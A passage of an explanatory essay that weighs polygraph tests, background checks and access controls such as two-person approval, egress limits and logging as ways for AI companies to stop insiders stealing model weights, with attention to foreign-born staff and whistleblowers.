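AI models can be stolen by copying, which strengthens the case for catching a spy early. Stolen uranium leaves a gap in the inventory, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. It also can't get the copy back, so a single theft could be enough for it to lose control of the model.

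On the other hand, the thief has to move a very large file through computers that the company controls. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice. Because the company can guard the file directly, it has less reason to rely on screening. Nobody can memorize a trillion numbers, although an AI researcher can carry a new training method home in his head, just as a weapons designer could carry a valuable idea.

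The companies' dependence on foreign-born staff is a strong argument against the polygraph. As of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to figures cited by Just Security. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

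Test questions about foreign contacts would be especially stressful for people who have many innocent ones. A mistake would also harm them more. An engineer on a temporary work visa who loses a job usually has no more than 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Fear of that could raise the false-positive rate among the people examiners would already be most inclined to suspect.

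Screening is also more likely to drive away staff at an AI company than at a weapons laboratory, because rival companies compete for them. In 1999 a nuclear weapons designer who refused the polygraph had almost nowhere else in the country to do the same work. Weapons scientists predicted many departures, but nobody ever documented them. An AI researcher can often do the same job at a rival company, perhaps for more money, and California does not enforce agreements that forbid it. If every major developer had to give the same test, researchers could not avoid it by moving to another one, but they could still go abroad.

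Outsiders also rely on AI companies' employees to warn them when something is wrong. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Bot Mutiny reports that in October OpenAI was defending its decision to fire three safety researchers, who denied wrongdoing.

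A counterintelligence test at an AI company would almost certainly include a question about giving confidential information to outsiders. An engineer who had warned a regulator about a dangerous model might react to it as strongly as a spy would. The examiner could then press for an explanation, and the engineer would have to lie or reveal the report. Even a company that never meant to use the test to identify whistleblowers would have trouble convincing its staff of that.

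### The case for polygraph tests

A sensible polygraph program for AI developers would be very small. Suppose 30 people can copy a model's weights on their own. Government examiners could test them under the contractor exemption, if it applied, and ask only about spying, sabotage and theft of weights. With the sensitive cutoff, about five innocent people would fail. The company could watch them more closely for a while without suspending them. Like the NSA's mathematicians, new staff would know about the test before they took the job.

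Such a program might deter a spy from seeking one of the 30 jobs, and agencies that use the polygraph say it prompts unexpected admissions. The possible loss is also so large that a developer might reasonably accept five false alarms for a fair chance of preventing it.

However, a company that can name the 30 people who could copy the weights without anyone else's approval can change its systems to require a second person to approve each copy. This would also stop a spy who had passed the polygraph, without putting five innocent people under suspicion. The polygraph makes more sense after a theft, when the company has evidence against particular people.

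### The case for background checks

Checks on identity, past employment and outside income are easier to defend because they target methods that spies and thieves have used against technology companies, including false names, secret second jobs and payments from foreign officials. A company can also verify the facts.

Just Security recommends matching the checks to the harm a person could do. For most employees, developers would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face checks modeled on the government's 13 clearance guidelines, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

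The article also describes an export rule that is fairer than a ban on foreign staff. Under part of the US arms regulations, nationality alone does not bar a person from technical data. Employers can instead check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with those countries' agents. Such contacts are a better indication of risk than birthplace, though regular travel to see one's parents is common and usually innocent.

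Even good background checks would miss a spy with a real name and a clean record, or someone who turned to theft only years later. An AI company that followed all the government's guidelines would also gather intimate details about people who might one day criticize it in public. AI companies should adopt the guidelines on foreign influence, money and dishonesty, and leave out most of the rest.

### The case for controlling access

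A company can make theft harder without identifying spies by limiting who has access to the weights. If it cut that group from 2,000 people to 200 and the two spies were spread at random among the 2,000, there would be an 81 percent chance that neither kept their access. Real spies would try to be among the 200, so the true figure would be lower, but the company could vet 200 people far more carefully than 2,000.

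Two-person approval works in a similar way. If two of 2,000 people were spies and the system chose each approver at random, a spy's request would have a 1 in 1,999 chance of going to the other spy. A spy who could choose the approver would get approval much more easily. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that its protections for model weights included two-party authorization and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

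Logging helps with whatever gets past these limits. Ordinary logs record who opened which file, but an employee at an AI company can ask an unreleased model to produce sensitive technical information that is not stored in any file. Just Security therefore recommends logging what people type into internal models and what comes out.

These controls slow work down, which matters to companies racing one another. Researchers need to run experiments on the models, and if they have to approve hundreds of requests a week, they will stop reading them. System administrators may be able to switch the logs off. Ding got around Google's monitoring for a time using only a notes application. The recorder at OpenAI was apparently meant to capture conversations, which limits on file transfers would not have protected. No one has published a measure of how many thefts such controls prevent, and the lack of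 one also weakened the Sandia scientists' case for them in 1999.

Still, failures of these controls do less harm than those of a polygraph. A control that is too strict delays someone's work for an hour, whereas a false positive on a polygraph can end a career. Companies can also test controls directly by paying a team to try to steal a file, but they can't test a lie detector on real spies.

Like the polygraph, a record of everything employees read and write can expose someone who has warned a regulator. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report serious dangers, and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous way to report them internally. That channel can be anonymous only if the people who look for spies cannot read its logs.
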